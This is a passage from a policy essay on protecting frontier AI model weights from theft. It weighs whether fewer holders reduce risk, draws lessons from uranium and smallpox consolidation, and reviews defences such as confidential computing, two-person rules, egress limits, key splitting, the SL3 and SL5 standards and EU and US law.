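| One holder, and the attacker redirects its effort | 4 | 5% | 18.5% |
| One holder, and the attacker doesn't redirect its effort | 1 | 5% | 5.0% |
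| One holder with half the risk per attempt | 4 | 2.5% | 9.6% |
| One holder with half the risk per attempt, and twice the attempts | 8 | 2.5% | 18.3% |

When each attempt has only a small chance of success, the total risk is roughly the number of attempts multiplied by the chance per attempt. A merger that halves the chance per attempt therefore barely reduces the total risk if it also makes the attacker try twice as often. Because of this possibility, Hadshar and Davidson do not conclude that a single project would have its weights stolen less often.

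If attackers do redirect their effort, fewer holders are safer only if they are better protected or depend on fewer suppliers. Suppose each of four holders has 50 suppliers, 30 shared by all four and 20 of its own, for a total of 110. If each supplier has a 0.1% chance a year of having a flaw that exposes the weights, going from four holders to one cuts the yearly chance of at least one such flaw from 10.4% to 4.9%. Part of this reduction should last even if attackers search the remaining suppliers harder, because they can't find flaws that don't exist.

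How far attackers would redirect their effort depends on who they are and what defences they face. An intelligence service under orders to get a frontier model would presumably move its people to the remaining holder. A criminal group might switch to a target outside AI, such as a bank. If the remaining holder relies mainly on a defence that holds up under repeated attempts, such as an isolated network, extra attempts add little risk. Removing weak holders would then lower the risk substantially, even if the attacker made just as many attempts as before.

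A government that wants fewer thefts should choose carefully which holders to remove. Removing the least secure holder helps against any attacker that would have targeted it. Removing a well-secured holder and moving its work to a less secure one would make theft more likely, even though there would be fewer holders.

### Comparing at the same date or the same capability

Another reply to Forethought argued that the note compares one project with several at the same moment, when it should compare them at the same level of capability. A merged project with everyone's computing power might have a better model by a given date, and thieves would want it more. But a separate company that reached the same capability a year later would be just as tempting a target. The commenter concluded that, at equal capability, the merged project should lose its weights less often because it is better protected.

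This objection is mostly right about incentives, because a model's value to a thief depends on what it can do, regardless of who built it. But the objection leaves out preparation time. If a merged project reaches a dangerous level of capability six months sooner, its security team has six months less to prepare. Anthropic already expects that its models could automate research several months before it finishes its main security improvements, and a merger that sped up AI but not security would widen that gap.

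Forethought's critics disagreed about whether a merger would speed up AI. Some expected bureaucracy and the loss of competition to slow it down a lot. Another thought a single project could more easily pause to investigate a warning sign, since no American rival would overtake it in the meantime. If a merger did slow AI down, the security team would have more time for each level of capability, which would strengthen the security case for merging.

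Davidson answered that if the US government decided to pool everything and build AGI as fast as possible, China would try much harder to steal the weights than if private companies had reached the same capability on their own. Hadshar added that China would have more reason to believe that AGI was decisive and that the US was out to dominate. The commenter found this plausible but preferred the word "motivation" to "incentive", and Hadshar changed the note.

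The commenter also pointed out that a government might merge projects to make AI safe rather than to beat China, which would presumably alarm China less. Hadshar thought that motive much less likely. Davidson's argument has probably lost some force since 2024, though, because Chinese companies have already gone to great lengths to copy American models, according to American intelligence agencies. China would therefore hardly need a US merger to realize that the models are valuable.

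One commenter also doubted that early attacks would do much harm, because a model stolen before AI becomes dangerous or speeds up research gives the thief relatively little. Hadshar accepted this but wasn't confident that strong security would be in place before the models became dangerous, with or without a merger. An early attacker may also keep its access to the developer's systems and use it to steal a stronger model later.

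### Lesser thieves and China

Forethought concludes that the net effect of a merger on theft is unclear, but that a merger is more likely to stop less capable attackers than China. A merged project would be harder to steal from, so fewer attackers would succeed. But China is among the most capable, and it has more reason than most to steal the model because it is racing the US. Security that stops a criminal group may only lead China to spend more on the theft.

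One commenter found this confusing, because making theft harder should deter China as it would anyone else. Hadshar agreed, all else being equal, but replied that the same increase in difficulty deters a more competent attacker less. She added that a merger could increase China's motivation by making China less likely to reach AGI first without stealing.

RAND's security levels help show when she would be right. Suppose the weakest of several projects is at SL2 and a merged one would be at SL4. The criminal syndicates and industrial spies in class OC3 could steal the weights from the weak project but not from the merged one. China would need one of its rare OC5 operations to rob the merged project, whereas an OC4 operation would be enough against the weak one.

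Whether the merger raised China's chance of getting a model would depend on how likely China was to launch an OC5 operation. In an invented example, China makes ten OC4 attempts on separate projects, each with a 5% chance of success, which gives it a 40% chance of getting a model. Those attempts would fail against the merged project, but a single OC5 operation would have a 60% chance of success. The merger then lowers China's chance only if China is less than two-thirds likely to launch the OC5 operation. China would have an obvious reason to launch one against a project that the US government had declared a national priority.

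The value of a merger therefore depends on which thief a government fears. Closing the holders with the weakest security would help a government that fears terrorists will steal a model that can design pathogens, even if China's chances of stealing one stayed the same. It might do very little for a government worried mainly about its lead over China.

### The cost of having only one

Although a merger might improve security, Hadshar and Davidson tentatively think it would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power. They worry that a single project with the best AI and close ties to the government would make a coup or a permanent dictatorship easier.

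Some ways of limiting that power would create more copies of the weights. In one option from Forethought's note, the central project would do only the main training and the safety tests, and several private companies would adapt its models and compete to sell them. A commenter who liked this idea suggested more than five companies. If they all got the weights, there would be about as many holders as there are today, all with versions of the same model. The companies could instead adapt the model through a service run by the central project, which would keep the weights in one place but make the companies dependent on the project.

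Hadshar and Davidson also suggest a rule to stop the leader from pulling too far ahead in a world with several projects. The leader would have to sell its rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power (computing power adjusted for better methods) of its best one. The law would thus spread the weights of the leader's second-best models to its rivals. A country might accept this if it feared one company becoming too powerful more than it feared theft.

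A moderate reduction might avoid the worst of both problems. In a later exchange with Scher, one of the note's two authors thought that two projects were probably better than either one or six. This judgement covered all the risks, including careless racing between companies, not just theft.

Other commenters suggested a single global project, which would give China a share in the model and so less reason to steal it. One of them expected most states capable of the theft to join. Another thought spies inside the joint project would pass what they learned to secret national projects. Hadshar thought it very unlikely that the US and China would agree to work together, which makes this the least likely of the proposals to happen.

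### What happened with uranium and smallpox

Governments have already reduced the number of places that hold uranium or plutonium that could be used in a weapon. Highly enriched uranium can fuel a research reactor, but a thief with about 25 kilograms of it could try to make a bomb. More than 50 countries had at least a kilogram of weapons-usable material in the early 1990s, but only 22 did by 2018.

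The US and its partners did this by moving uranium out of poorly guarded sites and giving their owners a substitute. In 1994, an American team flew about 600 kilograms of uranium out of a metals plant in Kazakhstan, enough for about two dozen bombs. Around 100 research reactors have since closed or switched to fuel that isn't enriched enough for a weapon. Altogether, American programmes have removed or confirmed the disposal of about seven tonnes of uranium and plutonium.

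Seven tonnes is well under 1% of the world's highly enriched uranium, nearly all of which belongs to countries with nuclear weapons. The programmes hardly changed the total, but they more than halved the number of countries where a thief could look for it. They also concentrated on sites that had weak security or little need for the material, which is more selective than merging everything into one place.

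The remaining sites still had to be secure. The uranium from Kazakhstan went to Oak Ridge in Tennessee, where the US has since built its main store for the material. In July 2012, an 82-year-old nun and two other peace activists cut through the fences there and painted slogans on the outside of the building. They were not close to taking any uranium, but they should never have been able to reach the building. Keeping a dangerous material in one place gives the owner a reason to protect that place well, but doesn't guarantee that the owner will do so.

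The smallpox virus is a more extreme example of consolidation. Around 75 laboratories held it in the mid-1970s. In 1978, after the disease had stopped spreading naturally, a medical photographer in Birmingham, England, caught it in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory, and died. The death made other laboratories more willing to destroy their samples or hand them over. By 1984, only two official collections remained, in Atlanta and Moscow. The Moscow collection later moved to Siberia.

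Then, in July 2014, government scientists clearing out a cold-storage room near Washington found six forgotten vials of smallpox virus. The vials dated from around the 1950s, and the virus in two of them could still grow. For 30 years the official count of sites holding the virus had been two, when there were at least three. The laboratory had passed from one agency to another in the 1970s, and people had lost track of what was in the boxes.

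The two official holders were not equally trustworthy either. Ken Alibek, a senior scientist in the Soviet biological weapons programme who later moved to the US, said that the Soviet Union had secretly produced smallpox virus by the tonne. Reducing the number of holders made an accidental release or a theft less likely, but it did not restrain the Soviet Union.

### Why weights are harder to gather up

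An owner who weighs a uranium stockpile carefully enough can notice when a bomb's worth is missing, but copying a model's weights removes nothing from the original. In this respect model weights are more like smallpox, since a thief could take a tiny sample and grow more, and the vial would look almost the same.

Stolen uranium can also be recovered. In December 1994, Czech police seized 2.7 kilograms of highly enriched uranium from a car in Prague, so nobody could use it in a bomb. If police seized a drive with a stolen model on it, they couldn't know whether the thief had made other copies. Moving uranium out of a weak site ends the risk from that site, provided none is already missing. A developer that deletes its model from a weak host can prevent future thefts there, but it can't undo an earlier theft, which it may not know about.

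It is harder to confirm that a model has been deleted than that physical material has been removed. The American team in Kazakhstan could weigh what it took away. A host could honestly report that it had deleted a model but have missed a backup, as the laboratory near Washington missed its vials. Even one forgotten copy would make the official count of holders wrong.

Uranium and frozen virus stay dangerous for decades, but the lead a thief gains from a stolen model fades within months, even if the model can still be misused. A country that wants to protect its lead can therefore concentrate on who gets the next model instead of tracking down every old copy.

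The disadvantage is that a developer has to decide again with each release which hosts will get a copy, whereas Kazakhstan's uranium had to be removed only once. Because the developer can't recall a copy, its best chance to limit the number of holders is before it sends the first one.

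## How can many holders be made harder to rob?

Before sharing a copy of the weights, the developer can decide who gets it, in what form and on what conditions. Some measures reduce the number of holders. Others reduce the chance of theft from each holder, the weaknesses that holders share, or the loss from a theft. A measure that improves one of these can make another worse.

In this invented example, a developer has a 5% chance of theft each year and three hosts have a 10% chance each. If these risks are independent, the chance of at least one theft in a year is 31%. The table applies one measure at a time to this example, and the size of each effect is a guess.

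| Measure | What it changes | Chance of at least one theft |
|---|---|---|
| None | Nothing | 31% |
| One host gives up its copy and gets answers instead | Number of holders | 23% |
| Every host must reach the developer's 5% | Each host's risk | 19% |
| A limit on outgoing data halves the risk at every site | Each holder's risk | 16% |
| The same limit everywhere except at one host | Each holder's risk but one | 21% |
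| Encryption cuts each host's risk to 2%, but all three use a chip with a 1% chance of a flaw that exposes the weights | Each host's risk; shared weaknesses | 11% |

### Answers instead of a copy

The simplest measure is to give a partner the model's answers and keep the file, so that the partner never becomes a holder.

Developers already serve nearly all their customers this way, so the technology is mature. Forethought includes the same arrangement in its draft treaty for an international AI project. Non-member countries could buy access to the project's models, provided they did not attack members or train very large models without permission. They would also get a share of the profits, which would give them a reason not to steal the weights.

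Remote access doesn't suit a laboratory whose data can't leave the building, or a government that fears being cut off. It also can't replace Anthropic's arrangement with SpaceX, because Anthropic needs SpaceX's machines to produce the answers. Remote access can therefore replace the copies that customers would hold, but the machines that serve those customers still need copies.

If a customer must have a copy, the developer can supply an older model, as Google in effect does with Gemini on customers' premises. This doesn't make theft less likely, but it reduces what a thief would gain.

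### Fewer copies and fewer people

Most copies of a model appear after training. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting models in rented data centres, explains that weights change constantly during training and stay on tightly controlled systems. Once the model is deployed, finished copies remain for long periods in the memory of other companies' accelerators. A developer can reduce the number of copies by using fewer sites and deleting old versions promptly, but this reduces its capacity and may slow service to distant customers.

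Holders can also let fewer people copy the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) sorts jobs into five levels by how close they bring someone to the weights. It requires two people to approve any critical operation on the most sensitive models, and two authorised people to be present in the rooms that house them.

Requiring two people to copy the weights can make insider theft much less likely. Suppose 100 employees could each copy the weights alone, and each has an independent 0.1% chance a year of helping a thief. The chance that at least one would help is 9.5%. If copying takes two of them, the chance that at least two would help is only about 0.5%. The real improvement would be smaller, because an intelligence service that had recruited one employee would look for a second. A hacker who took over the approval system might not need any employee's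 help.

Any holder could adopt these rules fairly quickly. RAND judged in 2024 that developers could carry out most of its urgent recommendations within about a year if they prioritized them, but that they had not yet fully done so. Vetting employees is harder. Thiergart and colleagues propose that companies have employees fill in a background form modelled on the US government's and screen them again every 13 to 18 months. They concede that private vetting has inherent limits and that companies may need the government's help.

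The developer's staff rules also don't protect against theft by a host's technicians. The host must either adopt similar rules or hold a copy of the weights that its technicians can't read.

### Weights that a host can run but not read

Google's connected Gemini servers already use confidential computing to keep the weights encrypted while the model runs. When the host's machine starts, its chips measure the software they are about to run and sign the result with a secret key that the manufacturer built into them. The developer checks the signed result before sending the sealed-off part of the machine the key that unlocks the weights.

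The slowdown from protecting weights this way used to be a serious objection. *LLMs in Cloud* (2026) warns that large models don't fit into conventional sealed areas and that moving encrypted data causes immense delays. Measurements on newer chips are much more encouraging. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, puts the slowdown at under 7% for a small version of Meta's Llama model and near zero for one almost nine times as large, presumably because the larger model spends more of its time calculating and less moving data in and out. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that, after changes to software and settings, protected models ran almost as fast as unprotected ones. Lost speed is therefore a poor reason to leave the weights readable on recent hardware.

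*Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a commercial service on Microsoft's Azure that publishes rules for which model and software its sealed machines may run. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential computing to their main services. If those projects succeed, Microsoft and Amazon would hold the weights without being able to read them.

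Gekker and colleagues nevertheless see a substantial gap between demonstrations and production systems. Companies still have to manage keys for huge numbers of machines, monitor systems they can't look inside, and investigate break-ins without opening the sealed area.

A host that owns the building can also attack the hardware. *CloakLM* describes an attacker who attaches a device to the link between a server's main processor and its accelerators and reconstructs the weights from the traffic. Encrypting that link should defeat the simplest version of this attack. But Thiergart and colleagues note that the security claims for commercial AI chips exclude physical attacks, and that Nvidia's Blackwell chips still rely on the main processor for part of their protection. An attacker might also combine several permitted operations in a way that leaks the weights, and current systems have no mechanism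 to prevent this.

The developer must also trust the chip maker and, to some extent, the host. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* notes that chip makers and cloud companies essentially build these products together. A flaw in the chips could also expose every host that uses them. In the table, encryption cuts the total risk by almost two-thirds but raises the chance that all three hosts lose their weights from one in 1,000 to about one in 100. That increase matters mainly if each host has a different developer's model.

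### Sealed hardware

A secure weight module would keep the weights in a device designed to resist being opened. Gekker and colleagues asked experts in industry, government and civil society to rank AI security projects, and the experts placed these modules eighth in importance and confidential computing fourth.

*Model-Native Computing Architecture* (2026) describes two other ways to tie weights to hardware. One uses tiny manufacturing differences that make every chip unique. The weights are still sent as a file, but they work properly only on the matching chip. The other, more radical method builds the weights permanently into the chip's transistors, which leaves no file on the host's disk to copy.

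A permanent chip can't receive the next version of the model, and designing and making a replacement would usually take longer than the few months before open models catch up. Such a chip would therefore suit a government that wants a dependable older model better than a cloud company that sells the newest one.

A sealed device can show that someone has tampered with it or respond by erasing its contents. Erasure suits weights because the developer has other copies and loses only some time. It would be most useful at sites where the host might suddenly lose control of the building. Drone strikes hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026, according to *Data Center Security* (2026), a guide by the law firm WilmerHale.

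These protections are still mostly research projects. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) explains that AI chips need powerful cooling and very fast links to other chips, so pipes and cables have to pass through any sealed case. It also found little evidence of how well tamper-proofing works in practice. Chip makers would have to add the stronger features before a design goes to the factory, so a developer must ask for them years in advance.

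### Limits on what can leave

A hardware limit on how fast data can leave a holder's systems makes copying the weights slow, even if nobody notices the intruder. The limit can apply only to outgoing data, so the developer can still deliver new models at full speed.

*Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) stresses that the limit works only if it covers every outgoing connection at every place the weights are stored. In the table, leaving out one host removes nearly a third of the benefit, and the loss would be larger if attackers focused on that host.

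The limit is also awkward for a cloud company, which sends out backups, videos and web pages for thousands of customers. It would have to put the machines that run the model on a separate network with its own narrow connection. Thiergart and colleagues suggest saving capacity by removing the model's working notes from its answers before they cross the boundary. Their approach relies on the weights being much larger than everything that legitimately needs to leave.

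That assumption is becoming less safe. In *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft*, Brown, Rivera and colleagues (2026) compressed small open models more than 16-fold with little loss of ability, which weakens any defence that relies on file size. A network limit also wouldn't stop someone from walking out with a drive.

### Splitting the key

Forethought's international project might use a method called Shamir's secret sharing to divide encrypted weights among its members. A developer could use the same method to divide the key to a stored copy among several organisations.

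In a simple version, any two of three parties can recover a secret number. Someone draws a random straight line that crosses the vertical axis at the secret and gives each party one point on the line. If the secret is 7 and the line rises by 3 at each step, the three points are at heights 10, 13 and 16. Any two of them determine the line, which crosses the axis at 7. One point alone reveals nothing about the secret, because lines through it can cross the axis at any height. To require four parties instead of two, the method uses a curve that takes four points to determine. Real systems apply the same principle using arithmetic on a limited set of numbers.

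If each of the three parties has an independent 5% chance of losing its part in a year, the chance that a thief gets two parts is

3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

Requiring all three parts lowers this to about one in 8,000. But any party could then block the others by refusing to cooperate or losing its part. A government that fears being cut off would want to require fewer parts than a developer that fears theft.

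The mathematics of splitting data is mature, and companies already use it to protect valuable keys. But the parts must still be combined to run the model, because methods for computing on divided data have been far too slow for frontier models. Splitting therefore protects backups and copies in transit much better than it protects a copy that is answering questions.

Forethought's proposal would also give every founding country a switch that could shut down the project's data centres. This could stop one member from misusing the model on those machines, but would not affect a stolen copy elsewhere.

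### A minimum standard for every host

A developer that relies on hosts to install and maintain these protections needs a standard that the hosts must meet. RAND's *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)* (2026) offers a plausible minimum. It turns SL3 into 262 controls, adapted from a catalogue by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). The controls address 31 of the more feasible attack vectors, and RAND thinks an organisation could introduce them step by step within six to 12 months. A developer could give a prospective host a year's notice and withhold the weights until it complied.

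A host that met SL3 might still lose the weights to a state, but the standard would exclude or improve the weakest hosts.

Standards bodies have begun to write security rules for the companies that own AI hardware. Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms* (2026) describes a European specification that prohibits remote logins to the most powerful administrator accounts, requires hosts to separate different customers' work on shared accelerators, and includes decryption tied to particular hardware. Mondaq's *A New Framework For AI Data Center Security* describes a NIST draft that treats the security of AI data centres as a responsibility shared by operators, their tenants and model owners. The draft is voluntary for private companies, though its recommendations could later enter government contracts.

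Someone has to check that holders follow a security standard, especially hosts the developer doesn't control. Gekker and colleagues write that AI security standards have multiplied while regulators and companies still lack practical ways to verify compliance. They recommend that governments test companies' security by attacking them, and mention the inspectors who work full-time at American nuclear plants as a possible model. Three of the authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security tests and audits and could profit if others took this advice. They disclose this, and RAND had independent reviewers look for bias. Whatever their interests, a contract can't improve a host's security if nobody checks whether the host follows it.

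### The SL5 standard

The most demanding plan so far comes from the SL5 Task Force, the cross-industry group that Thiergart co-leads. In March 2026, it published version 0.1 of its standard, whose 43 controls, grouped into ten families, supplement NIST's catalogue.

This first draft covers only what an organisation must plan years ahead, such as buildings, chips and specialised staff. The full standard will need many more controls. The model would run in a "weight enclave", an isolated part of a network with no outside connections. Each enclave must fit in one building, and only tested and signed code may run there. The surrounding rooms would generally have no windows and would be shielded against leaking radio signals. Encrypted data travelling between sites must pass through two encryption devices from different suppliers, so that a flaw in one device doesn't expose the data.

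The SL5 Task Force wants American developers to have the option of reaching SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to put it in place within six months of deciding to. Its introductory page, *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, gives the second target as three to six months. The group expects that without special effort, SL5 will probably arrive after AI can automate AI research. Even the 2028/2029 target could be too late for Anthropic, which thinks its models might be able to do that in early 2027.

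The SL5 standard would do little to protect models that the public already uses. An SL5 network has no publicly accessible parts, so a cloud company could not serve ordinary customers from it. The standard suits the unreleased models that a state would most want to steal, and it would probably reduce the number of places that hold them, because every site must meet the whole standard. Large amounts of data would have to be moved between enclaves on encrypted drives, which might make it impossible to train one model across several cities.

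A developer's own security chief could certify its buildings under the draft. Thiergart and colleagues list this as an open question because such a certificate may mean much less than a government's.

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) is more optimistic about sites that only run finished models. It proposes SL5 centres with one-way data links, simple, purpose-built parts, and mathematical proofs that the most important parts behave as intended. RAND says these centres can be built now with proven technology, whereas in 2024 it doubted that anyone could achieve SL5. The new design avoids some of the difficulty by keeping the software unchanged and restricting connections. A research laboratory could hardly work under those limits, but a classified government site might. If RAND is right, a government's copy could become better protected than the developer's own, though RAND's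 proposal is so far only a design.

### Whom the law covers

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to protect the model and its physical infrastructure. Its Code of Practice, from July 2025, describes one way to comply. Signing the Code is voluntary, but the Act's requirement applies either way.

The Code's signatories must say which attackers their security should stop, including insiders as well as outsiders who don't work for a state. For weights that aren't public, the Code calls for a register of every device and location that stores them, encryption during storage and transport, and confidential computing where appropriate. A company may use other measures that achieve the same ends. The commitment lasts until the developer publishes or securely deletes the weights, but it doesn't apply to a model less capable than one that anyone can download.

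The register should include copies on a host's machines, but the Code puts the duty on the developer. A cloud company that only runs the model is accountable to the developer under their contract. Amazon and Microsoft signed the Code as developers of their own models. The Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, so it does not cover some government copies.

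California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to companies that train models with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that describes how they secure unreleased weights. The law doesn't set a minimum level of security. A theft of weights counts as a "critical safety incident" only if it leads to death or injury, so a developer would not have to report a theft by a foreign intelligence service that took the weights for research.

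New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027. As amended, it largely follows California's approach and also regulates developers, but it gives them 72 hours to report an incident instead of California's 15 days. A duty on whoever trains a model doesn't cover an organisation that only stores it, so Illinois's SB 315 also needs to be checked for whether it covers such organisations.

In Europe, California and New York, then, a cloud company, customer or government doesn't take on these duties just by having a copy. Other American rules do apply to data centre owners. WilmerHale lists foreign investment reviews, restrictions on sensitive data and export controls, but these are not security standards for weights. In January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule that would have required licences to send the most powerful closed models to many countries. In May, days before companies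 had to comply, it announced that it would withdraw the rule.

Lawmakers have filled similar gaps in other industries. RAND studied nuclear, chemical and health-care regulation for lessons on enforcing security standards at AI developers. American nuclear law requires a licence to possess weapons-usable material, whoever produced it. Health privacy law applies to hospitals and also directly to many of the contractors they hire to handle patients' records. A similar law for frontier weights could require every holder to meet a minimum security standard before receiving a copy, and to report any suspected theft.

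### What happens to smaller holders

A high minimum would be hardest on smaller holders, because guards, shielded rooms and a round-the-clock security team don't become much cheaper when a company has fewer customers. If the protection cost $60 million a year, as in the earlier example, it would take less than 0.1% of revenue at a company with $65 billion a year but 60% at one with $100 million. Smaller clouds and poorer countries would drop out, and a few giant companies would hold the remaining copies, making them even more valuable targets.

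Most smaller organisations can use a frontier model without holding its weights. They can pay for access to a model hosted elsewhere, run an open model, or rent space in a shared data centre that already meets the security standard. Confidential computing may also make secure hosting cheaper, since fewer employees would be able to read the weights. If a country has good reasons to want its own host, its government can help pay for it. Gekker and colleagues recommend public investment in protections that individual companies can't justify commercially, and the same argument applies to a small host whose failure would harm people far beyond its customers.

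This answers most of the objection, but a country that wants a frontier model nobody else can switch off still needs its own copy of the weights. Holding that country to a lower security standard would give thieves the kind of poorly secured holder that the rule was meant to remove.

The standard could at least become less strict as a model ages. RAND's *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* argues that making a dangerous ability costlier to acquire delays its spread only for a limited time, because falling costs keep increasing the number of people who could get it anyway. Guarding last year's model as strictly as the newest one would therefore burden smaller holders for less and less benefit. The EU Code's security commitment already ends once a better model is free to download, and a minimum standard for hosts could do the same.
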